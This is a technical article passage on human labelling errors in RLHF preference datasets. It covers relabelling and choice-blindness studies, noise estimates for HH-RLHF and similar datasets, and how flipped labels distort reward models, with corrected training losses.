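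The participants had also recorded how strongly they preferred a response. They chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". A misclick should be about as likely on an easy pair as on a close one, so such a gap points to weak preferences rather than slips, but this one is small enough to be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changed answers were ties rather than reversals.

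Even the "much better" choices were far less stable than the step-by-step estimate suggests. If slips alone had caused the changes, participants would have had to flip 15% of these labels. That many misclicks seems unlikely when people are choosing between answers to their own questions. They may instead have cared about different things on different days, or read less carefully the second time.

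Comparing becomes harder as the options improve. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people labelled each pair of movements by a simulated robot that was learning to stand, walk or run. Early in training, when most movements looked random, the robot learned at least as well from the crowd's majority choices as from labels calculated from its true score. Later, when the movements were closer to the goal, the robot learned less well from the crowd's labels. Better language models could cause the same problem, because annotators would more often have to choose between two good answers that differ only slightly.

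Scores for single responses also vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM dataset for annotators who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and one to a real but unsettled view. They classed the remaining four as faults in the measurement. In one of these, a response merely repeated the prompt, and an annotator gave it 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another, apparently because they had not read it carefully the first time.

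Those four cases are the closest to lapses, which would make lapses about 9% of the total. But the researchers classified the cases by their content and did not ask the annotators why they gave those scores. A score of 10 for a harmless greeting could just as well be a slip. So could one of their examples from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but an annotator who briefly forgot which end of the scale meant "harmful" would have produced the same two scores.

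### When inconsistency has a direction

Inconsistency in PluriHarms did not average out over many annotators, although random inconsistency largely would. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each annotator's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

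The 18.6% represents only 17 to 28 prompts, depending on whether it covers one group of annotators or both. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Panels of five also change their verdicts by chance.

The measure of consistency is also open to doubt, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings within a theme than one who marks the whole theme as harmful, and so will score as less consistent. The result shows that filtering annotators can shift a dataset's verdicts in one direction, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve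 a reward model.

They also tried to use demographic, political and psychological information to predict who would be inconsistent, and found almost no connection. So a company could not remove the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

### Estimates of wrong labels in published datasets

Some researchers estimate the share of wrong labels without having people relabel the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a software package for finding suspicious labels. The usual procedure is to train a model on part of the data, have it predict the labels of the rest, and flag examples where it confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one.

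| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HelpSteer's annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, while HH-RLHF's chose between two responses, so we can't conclude that HH-RLHF's annotators erred eleven times as often. The table's 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so Pan and colleagues probably had the model judge each response on its own.

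A model in that position has to predict whether people preferred a response without seeing the alternative. Annotators may have chosen a poor response because the other one was worse. Given only the poor response, the model will predict that they rejected it, and Cleanlab may flag a correct label. A model that could not predict the choices at all would disagree with about half of them, and the figure for SHP is close to that. High percentages may therefore reflect how hard the labels are to predict as much as how many are wrong.

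A flag can also mean that the annotator had unusual taste or that the model was wrong. Cleanlab can miss errors too. If annotators regularly favour longer answers by accident, the model will learn that pattern, and Cleanlab will have no basis for flagging those labels.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating errors from disagreement. Eight reward models, most of them trained on other data, scored the pairs in HH-RLHF. In 7.11% of pairs, all eight scored the human's choice below the other response, and in another 18.66%, between five and seven did. Three new annotators then judged a sample of 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

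Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs that all eight models had rejected and where most of the new annotators also opposed the original label. They judged 64% of these to be plain mislabelling. In one, a user who liked board games for a date had asked for other ideas. The original annotator chose a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Even if that 64% held for every pair that the eight models rejected, plain mislabelling in this group would make up about 4.6% of the dataset. The samples were small, and there may be mislabelled pairs outside the group. A mislabelled pair isn't necessarily the result of a slip, since the annotator may have misunderstood the question or not read it. In another pair, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the annotator chose the response that advised talking to the dog over one that recommended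 a dog bed. That could be a slip, or the annotator may have liked the joke.

Estimates for this one dataset therefore differ enormously:

| Method, applied to HH-RLHF | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Cleanlab | 39% |
| Rejected by at least five of eight reward models | 26% |
| Flip rate needed to explain 63% agreement | 25% |
| Wu's estimate of the existing noise | 10 to 15% |
| Rejected by all eight reward models | 7% |
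| Plain mislabelling among those, at most | 4.6% |
| Slips and lapses, from the seven steps | 0.4 to 2.2% |

The methods with higher figures count more kinds of conflict. The share of HH-RLHF labels that a second person would dispute is near the top of the table, and the share that are slips is near the bottom.

### Failing to notice a changed choice

An annotator who misclicks might catch the error if the screen shows them what they chose. Wu tested a similar situation in an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the replacements right away.

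Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For each pair, they read the conversation, saw the two responses side by side and selected the one they preferred. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response and asked them to explain why they had preferred it. Four of these pages showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other response.

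The 50 participants had four swaps each, and they objected to 18 of the 200. The other 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%). The interval may be too narrow because it doesn't account for differences between participants. Eleven participants made all 18 detections, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps.

Wu then looked at what participants had written:

| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
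|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed them the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and they praised it for being specific and accurate.

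The 91% is how often participants failed to notice a changed record, not how often they misclicked. As far as anyone knows, they clicked on the response they meant to choose, and the experimenter then changed what the screen showed.

Participants could miss a swap and still have a real preference. In 69 cases, the reasons they gave still matched their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants described the swapping even though they had not objected to any swap. Some may have noticed and assumed that the website had a fault, or not wanted to make a fuss. Wu rightly argues that this makes no difference to the training data, since a wrong label stays wrong if the person who noticed it keeps quiet. But it matters a good deal for the theory that people make up their preferences as they go along.

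The experiment suggests that showing annotators their choice is a weak safeguard against slips. If they missed 91% of their own misclicks on a page like Wu's, the page would reduce uncorrected misclicks only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100. The real reduction is probably larger, because someone who presses the wrong button may notice as their finger moves, while Wu's participants had pressed the right one and had nothing to notice until the next page. Keeping both responses on screen would also make the error easier to see.

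Records can go wrong without any human slip. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labeled by an AI system. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

### Fatigue and the annotator's state

Labelling projects can last for weeks, and attention may decline long before they end. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. The researchers had the exact time of every label, though these were sentiment labels rather than preference labels.

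Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the last. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With five possible labels, these scores mean two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Annotators also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the batches went on, which could mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

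By far the most common conflict was between "negative" and "neutral", with 1,448 cases, and these became more frequent in the later batches. Random slips would not produce this pattern, because someone who presses the wrong button should sometimes mark a negative tweet as positive. The students were probably taking less care over a distinction that was difficult from the start.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend paying attention to scheduling, and note that the late batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. A simpler possible explanation for the 0.98 is that the students were sitting together and discussing the tweets, although they had been told to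 work independently.

Fatigue mostly adds noise, but an annotator's state could also push labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under lasting stress may come to prefer responses that are more emotionally validating. If many annotators work under the same stressful conditions, their preferences could shift together, and collecting more labels would not cancel the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare AI responses.

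### How to measure slips separately

To find the slip rate, a company needs comparisons in which disagreement is almost impossible, and the simplest are control items with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar AI responses are, included pairs of identical responses to test whether annotators would recognise an exact match. Measuring a low error rate takes many such items. If annotators got 2 out of 48 wrong, for example, the measured rate would be about 4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. With 10 errors in 1,000 items, the company could put the rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

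Annotators may recognise control items and take more care with them. An obvious pair also doesn't need close reading, so it will reveal misclicks but few overlooked lines. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, put the check inside the real task. Annotators had to identify which of the two versions placed the advertisement earlier and then submit its text. They could hardly get both right without looking at the responses.

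Repeated items measure consistency without anyone deciding which answer is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Reversing the order of the responses the second time also helps, because a person who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves.

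Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to judge someone's consistency. That many will identify an annotator who answers at random, but it is far too few to measure slips. A person with a 1% slip rate and otherwise stable preferences would contradict themselves on about 2% of repeats, so they would have a two-in-three chance of showing no contradictions in 20 repeats. To measure slips, a company would have to pool repeats from many annotators and use only clear pairs, so that contradictions from wavering preferences did not outnumber those from slips.

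Response times are of limited help in finding slips. They can expose an annotator who answers too fast to have read the text, but not a misclick, which takes no less time than a correct click. The students who labelled tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, yet their speed had no clear connection with how well they agreed. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators compare 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The study kept one suspiciously fast annotator, who turned out to be a professional reader and whose answers did not distort the overall results.

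A more powerful method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to what people perceive. In a typical experiment, people judge which of two lights is brighter. They make fewer errors as the difference grows, but even when it is unmistakable they occasionally give the wrong answer. Researchers describe these errors with a lapse rate, $\lambda$, the share of trials on which the answer has nothing to do with the lights. Adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula gives

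$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1 - \lambda)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The first term is $\lambda/2$ because half of the random answers will be A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models annotators the same way, assuming they either judge a pair carefully or choose at random. It proposes checking annotators against their own repeated answers instead of an expert's, since an expert may have different preferences.

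Researchers can estimate the lapse rate from pairs in which one response is obviously better. At a score difference of 5, the ordinary formula predicts that people will choose the worse response 0.7% of the time, and adding a lapse rate of 4% raises that to 2.6%. At a difference of 10, the ordinary formula predicts almost no errors, while the version with lapses still predicts 2%. If annotators choose the worse response in 2% of pairs however large the difference becomes, those errors cannot be due to the responses being close in quality.

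The scores must not come from a reward model trained on the same labels, because label errors would distort the scale. If each pair went to 50 people, as in Metcalf and colleagues' study, the answers from half of them could independently identify the obvious pairs, and the answers from the other half could be used to estimate the error rate.

The fitted rate would still combine misclicks with careless answers. To separate them, a company could ask annotators to confirm a sample of their choices immediately, while both responses are still on the screen. Annotators who misclicked could say which response they had meant, but those who had not read the responses would have to read them first.

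## What a wrong label does to a reward model in theory

Random slips shrink the gap between the scores a reward model gives two responses, but they seldom change which response scores higher. At the 0.4 to 2.2% flip rates estimated for careful annotators, a company can offset most of the damage by collecting a few per cent more labels. Errors that depend on what the responses contain are more harmful, because extra labels repeat them.

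### The flip model

Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ be the true difference between the scores of two responses. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator judges A better with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Suppose the annotator then records the opposite of that judgement with probability $e$, the flip rate, whatever the responses contain. A label for A can come about in two ways: the annotator judged A better and recorded it correctly, or judged B better and slipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

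$$P(\text{A recorded as better}) = (1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

With a flip rate of 5%, the probability that the label favors A lies between 5% and 95%, even if A is far better or worse than B.

The lapse-rate formula for annotators who sometimes click at random, $\lambda/2 + (1-\lambda)\sigma(\Delta)$, is the same model with $e = \lambda/2$. Half of the random clicks land on the response the annotator would have chosen anyway, so 10% random clicks are equivalent to a 5% flip rate, and nobody could distinguish the two using only the labels.

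Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. When fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, on the grounds that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero when one clip is far better than the other. This implies a flip rate of 5%, since a random answer is right half the time. That is more than twice the highest estimate for careful annotators, but their contractors took only three to five seconds per answer.

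### Which response wins, and by how much

Subtracting one half from both sides of the flip model shows what happens to the order of the two responses:

$$P(\text{A recorded as better}) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $e$ is below one half, the two sides have the same sign, so the better response still gets most of the labels. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the worse response would get most of them.

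The size of the difference does not survive. A reward model that makes no allowance for flips will settle on whatever difference reproduces the observed share of labels:

$$\Delta_{\text{fitted}} = \ln\frac{e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)}{1 - e - (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)}$$

| True difference | Fitted at e = 0.4% | Fitted at 1% | Fitted at 5% | Fitted at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
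| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 5.44 | 4.56 | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Upper limit | 5.52 | 4.60 | 2.94 | 1.39 |

Wrong labels multiply small reward differences by about $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong. They cap large differences at $\ln((1-e)/e)$, because a share $e$ of the labels favors the worse response even when it is obviously worse.

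Wrong labels limit the gap between two scores because training responds more strongly to labels the model rated unlikely. Each label pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Suppose A is the correct choice and the model scores it 5 higher than B. A label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.007, and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.993, so one wrong label cancels about 148 correct ones. At a flip rate of 5%, there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one, and the pulls balance when the gap is ln 19, or 2.9.

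Whether the shrinkage matters depends on how developers use the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model often needs only to rank responses correctly. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, shrinking the differences between scores does not change which response is kept.

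Score differences that are too small can do harm when the developer uses the scores to train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the ideal trained model gives each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, their true scores differ by 4, and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model should then give the worse response 1.8% of the time. With the fitted difference of 2.65, that rises to 6.6%. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the model would practically never give the worse response in either case, but a weaker penalty also leaves more room to exploit flaws in the reward model.

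### Responses that annotators never compare directly

The order is guaranteed only for responses that annotators compare with each other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that the usual fitting method recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Data with flipped labels do not follow it, so the fitted score differences need not add up. At a flip rate of 5%, two differences of 4 shrink to 2.65 each, for a total of 5.3, while a single difference of 8 shrinks to 2.94.

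That can reverse a ranking. In the following example, annotators compare X with W, Y with X, and Z with W any number of times, and flip 5% of the labels.

| Response | True score | Compared with | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | X and Z | 0 |
| X | 3 | W and Y | 2.28 |
| Y | 7 | X | 4.93 |
| Z | 8 | W | 2.94 |

The reward model ranks Z, the best response, well below Y. Even a flip rate of 0.4% would put them in the wrong order, with scores of 6.7 for Y and 5.4 for Z, and more labels on the same three pairs would not help.

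The example is extreme, because Z's score depends entirely on comparison with a response so poor that almost every label favouring it is a slip. But Sun and colleagues point out that developers typically have each response compared only once. They also show that estimated differences become unstable when the two responses are very unequal, and conclude that developers should compare responses of fairly similar quality. Comparing Y with Z directly would pull their scores towards the right order. Real reward models also calculate scores from features of the text, which Liu and colleagues describe as a logistic regression on the differences between responses. Labels on similar responses can therefore supply some of the missing comparisons.

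### How many more labels a company needs

Flipped labels bring the split closer to even, so more labels are needed to measure a preference. For two responses of nearly equal quality, a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the majority's margin by $1-2e$, while the chance variation stays about the same. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$.

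For clear-cut pairs the factor is larger. If $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the share of labels that A would get without flips and $q$ is its share with them, measuring the difference equally precisely takes

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

times as many labels, even for a developer who knows the flip rate.

| Flip rate | Nearly equal pair | True difference of 2 | True difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
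| 0.4% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.56 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 26 |

A reward model learns how large a clear difference is from the occasional sincere label for the worse response. At a true difference of 4, fewer than 2 labels in 100 sincerely favour the worse response, and a flip rate of 5% adds almost 5 accidental ones. It is still easy to tell which response is better, since more than 93 labels in 100 favour it.

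*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$ for a training method that corrects for flips. The proof covers simplified language models and assumes that the training responses are varied enough. At the estimated rates for careful annotators, a project would need 2 to 9% more labels on close pairs, which a large one could easily afford.

Much higher rates of wrong labels can be harmless if the errors are confined to close pairs, where the two responses are nearly equal. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels contradicted the true scores, and results still improved with model size along the same curve as with perfect labels, though they fit it slightly less closely. The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the wrong ones, unlike misclicks, were mostly on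 close pairs.

### Errors that depend on the responses

The results so far assume that every pair has the same flip rate, but annotators probably misread long or difficult responses more often than short, simple ones.

An error rate that depends on the true difference between two responses does not always harm the reward model. Sun and colleagues describe annotators who make fewer errors as that difference grows. In one version of their model, the annotator judges A better with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $k$ is the annotator's skill. Halving the skill halves every fitted difference, which keeps the differences in proportion and puts no upper limit on them.

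Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied classification into two classes when the error rate varies from item to item. They proved that label errors do not change the best guess for an item if its error rate is below one half and does not depend on which class is correct. So if a pair of long responses has a flip rate of 20% and a pair of short ones has a rate of 1%, a flexible reward model trained on enough labels will still score the better response higher in both pairs.

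However, the reward model will get the relative sizes of the advantages wrong. Suppose the better of two long responses has a true advantage of 3, and the better of two short ones has an advantage of 1.5. The model fits these as 1.2 and 1.5, so the larger advantage looks smaller. A language model trained on these scores is rewarded less for improving its long answers than its short ones, although the true gains are larger for the long ones. Menon and colleagues show that the full ranking does survive if errors become rarer as cases become clearer and a further technical condition holds. Length breaks that rule because a long response can be clearly better but still easy to misjudge, since it is tedious to read.

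Their proofs also assume a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. For simpler models, the guarantee can fail. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's 2008 proof that flipping labels at a single uniform rate can reduce some standard methods to little better than guessing when the model is restricted to a weighted sum of features. Large reward models are far more flexible than that, but they are trained on finite data.

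The worst case is an error rate that depends on which response is better. Suppose one response is longer and has its only fault near the end, and some annotators stop reading before they reach it. They will wrongly favour the longer response more often than the shorter one. Say they flip 10% of the labels that should go to the shorter response and 2% of those that should go to the longer one. If $p$ is the probability that an annotator who read everything would prefer the longer response, then

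$$P(\text{longer response recorded}) = 0.98\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)$$

When the two responses are equally good, the longer one gets 54% of the labels, and the reward model scores it 0.16 higher. The shorter response needs a true advantage of at least 0.18 to score higher. Although both error rates are far below one half, the model still misranks pairs in which the shorter response is only slightly better.

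*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes both kinds of error in its simulated annotators. Some flip their answer with a fixed probability, while "myopic" ones give more weight to the end of a video clip. The myopic annotators would always overrate a robot that stumbles at first and then recovers.

People who consistently depart from an expected answer are not always making errors. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose between pairs of crystals by looking at diagrams of their electronic structure, and compared the choices with a numerical score. The experts' votes conflicted with the score 21% of the time, but the researchers estimated that only about 5% of the 3,504 training labels were reversed.

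To see whether the rest was random, Okabe and colleagues had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs. Two experts who each departed from the score independently on 21% of pairs would disagree with each other on 33%. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than independent errors would produce, so the experts tended to depart from the score on the same crystals. Difficult comparisons could produce some of that overlap, but the researchers found it was too large for difficulty alone to explain. They concluded that the experts shared a criterion that the score did not capture. A developer who treated the whole 21% as noise and corrected it would have removed the experts' knowledge from the data.

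### Correcting the training for flips

Developers can allow for wrong labels by changing the loss, the number that training minimizes. The standard loss for one label is $-\ln\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser. This loss is close to zero when the model scores the recorded winner far above the loser, and large when it scores the winner far below. The simplest corrections require the developer to assume a flip rate, $\hat{e}$.

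Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. With an assumed rate of 5%, each label counts as 95% of a vote for the recorded winner and 5% of a vote for the other response:

$$\text{smoothed loss} = -(1-\hat{e})\ln\sigma(s) - \hat{e}\ln\sigma(-s)$$

Label smoothing keeps a single label from driving two scores ever further apart. But the smoothed loss is lowest at a difference of $\ln((1-\hat{e})/\hat{e})$ even when every label is correct, so smoothing shrinks score differences just as flipped labels do. If some labels are also flipped, the differences shrink twice.

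Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a variant for annotators who also say how strong their preference is. It might count "significantly better" as 95% of a vote and the three weaker grades as 85%, 75% and 65%. Training on these percentages in effect pushes the score differences toward 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the numbers are arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between the grades from the data instead.

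A second correction puts the flip model into the prediction itself, as Christiano and colleagues did:

$$\text{flip-model loss} = -\ln\left[\hat{e} + (1-2\hat{e})\,\sigma(s)\right]$$

When training assumes that some labels are slips, a label that strongly contradicts the model's scores has much less influence, because a slip could explain it. If the model scores the recorded winner 5 points below the loser, an assumed slip rate of 5% reduces the label's influence from 0.99 to 0.11.

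Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the expected effect of the flips instead. If $L$ is the standard loss for the recorded label and $L'$ is the standard loss for the opposite label, their loss is

$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{(1-\hat{e})\,L - \hat{e}\,L'}{1-2\hat{e}}$$

At an assumed flip rate of 5%, this is $1.056L - 0.056L'$. If that rate is right, its average over random flips equals the loss on the correct labels. A wrong label pulls harder in the wrong direction than before (1.05 instead of 0.99), but correct labels also pull harder, and there are more of them, so the errors cancel on average.

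With the right flip rate and enough labels, both the flip-model loss and the corrected loss recover the true difference, and they would also recover the true scores of W, X, Y and Z. The next table shows what happens when the developer assumes the wrong rate, for a pair with a true difference of 4 and a true flip rate of 5%.

| Assumed flip rate | Difference with label smoothing | Difference with either of the other two losses |
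|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1% | 2.51 | 2.80 |
| 5% (correct) | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 1.71 | No upper limit |

At an assumed rate of 10%, the flip model predicts that at least 10% of labels will go to the worse response. Only 6.6% do, so no finite score difference fits the labels, and training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it. If the true rate were 1% and the developer assumed 5%, this would happen to every pair with a true difference above 3.2. Assuming too low a rate only leaves part of the shrinkage in place, so a developer who is unsure should assume a low rate. Label smoothing is less sensitive to a wrong rate, since it keeps the two responses in the right order at any assumed rate below one half, but it never recovers the true difference.

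Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it in practice. For HH-RLHF, they tried 10, 20, 30 and 40% and got the best results with 10%, the lowest of these. That is still several times the estimate for slips, so the tuned rate probably covers other kinds of conflict too.

A developer can also estimate the flip rate while fitting the scores, since errors on very unequal pairs reveal it. The developer has to assume that most labels are right, because reversing every preference and replacing a flip rate of 5% with one of 95% gives exactly the same probabilities.

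### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate cannot correct errors that depend on the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a flip rate for each pair of responses from their length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's scores. Training starts with the language model's early preferences, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. It then alternates between improving the flip rate estimates and improving the language model. A label with an estimated flip rate of one half has no influence, and a label with a higher rate counts as the opposite preference.

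Xu and colleagues prove that this recovers the right preferences if the estimated flip rates are accurate. But they deliberately chose features that stay the same when the two responses swap places, such as their average length and the size of the gap in length. The method can therefore learn that annotators make more errors on long responses, but not that the errors favour the longer one, so the unearned bonus of 0.16 would remain.

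*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every label its own reliability, from 1 for correct to 0 for reversed, with a penalty that keeps most labels at exactly 1. It also proves a limit for any method with only one label per pair. If a label is equally likely beforehand to be correct or flipped, someone who knows the true score difference $\Delta$ and guesses which it is has an error rate of at least $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate. This minimum is 12% at a difference of 2 and 38% at a difference of 0.5.

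Real flips are much rarer than that, which makes them harder to pick out. Among 10,000 labels on pairs with a true difference of 4 and a flip rate of 1%, about 98 go to the worse response because of a slip, and about 178 because the annotator sincerely preferred it. Reversing all the labels that favor the worse response would be wrong nearly two times out of three. Among these labels, slips outnumber sincere choices only when the true difference exceeds $\ln((1-e)/e)$, which is 4.6 at a flip rate of 1%.

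*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for training simulated robots, is suitably cautious about reversing labels. It reverses a label only if the reward model gave it a probability below 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and discards less suspicious labels that still fit badly. Among labels that contradict the model at that score difference, slips outnumber sincere choices whenever the flip rate is above 0.1%. But the rule depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and with an overconfident model it would reverse valid labels.

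Pan and colleagues discard suspicious labels too. Their method compares the recorded labels with the model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the share that fits worst. The developer has to choose that share. Setting it too low leaves errors in the training data, while setting it too high removes unusual but genuine preferences.

All these methods judge labels with a model trained on those same labels, so, like Cleanlab, they can miss errors that annotators make consistently. If most annotators overlook faults at the end of long responses, the labels that look suspicious will be those of the few who read to the end.

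### Wrong labels in the test set

Slips also affect how accurate a reward model appears to be. Developers usually test it on labels that they kept out of training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Some of those labels are wrong as well. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it agrees with the annotators' considered judgement. If the test labels have a flip rate of $e$ and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model gets credit when both are right or both are wrong:

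$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a fraction $e$ of the test labels are flipped, a perfect reward model scores only $1-e$, or 95% at a flip rate of 5%. A better reward model or a corrected loss can't raise this limit, because it is a limit on measurement. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the true accuracy as $a = (\text{measured accuracy} - e)/(1-2e)$. At a flip rate of 5%, a measured accuracy of 90% would mean a true accuracy of 94.4%.

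Flipped labels in the test set hide progress most when models are already good. If a developer halves a model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, its measured accuracy rises only from 93.2% to 94.1%. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone can move either score by about 1.5 points either way. But random flips don't favour either model, so with enough test pairs the better one will still score higher.

At the estimated rates of slips and lapses, a perfect reward model would score between 97.8% and 99.6%. A flip rate of 25% would explain all the disagreement in HH-RLHF, but it would also limit a perfect model to 75%. Most of that disagreement is probably not error, so applying the formula and reporting the result as the model's "true" accuracy would be misleading.

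A reward model can score above the $1-e$ limit if it makes the same errors as the annotators. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong and all the errors favour longer responses in a predictable way. A model trained on labels collected with the same screen could learn to reproduce these errors and score 100%, although its true accuracy would be 95%. A score above $1-e$ is a reason to check the test labels, ideally against judgements collected with a different screen and more time to read.

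## What experiments with wrong labels have found

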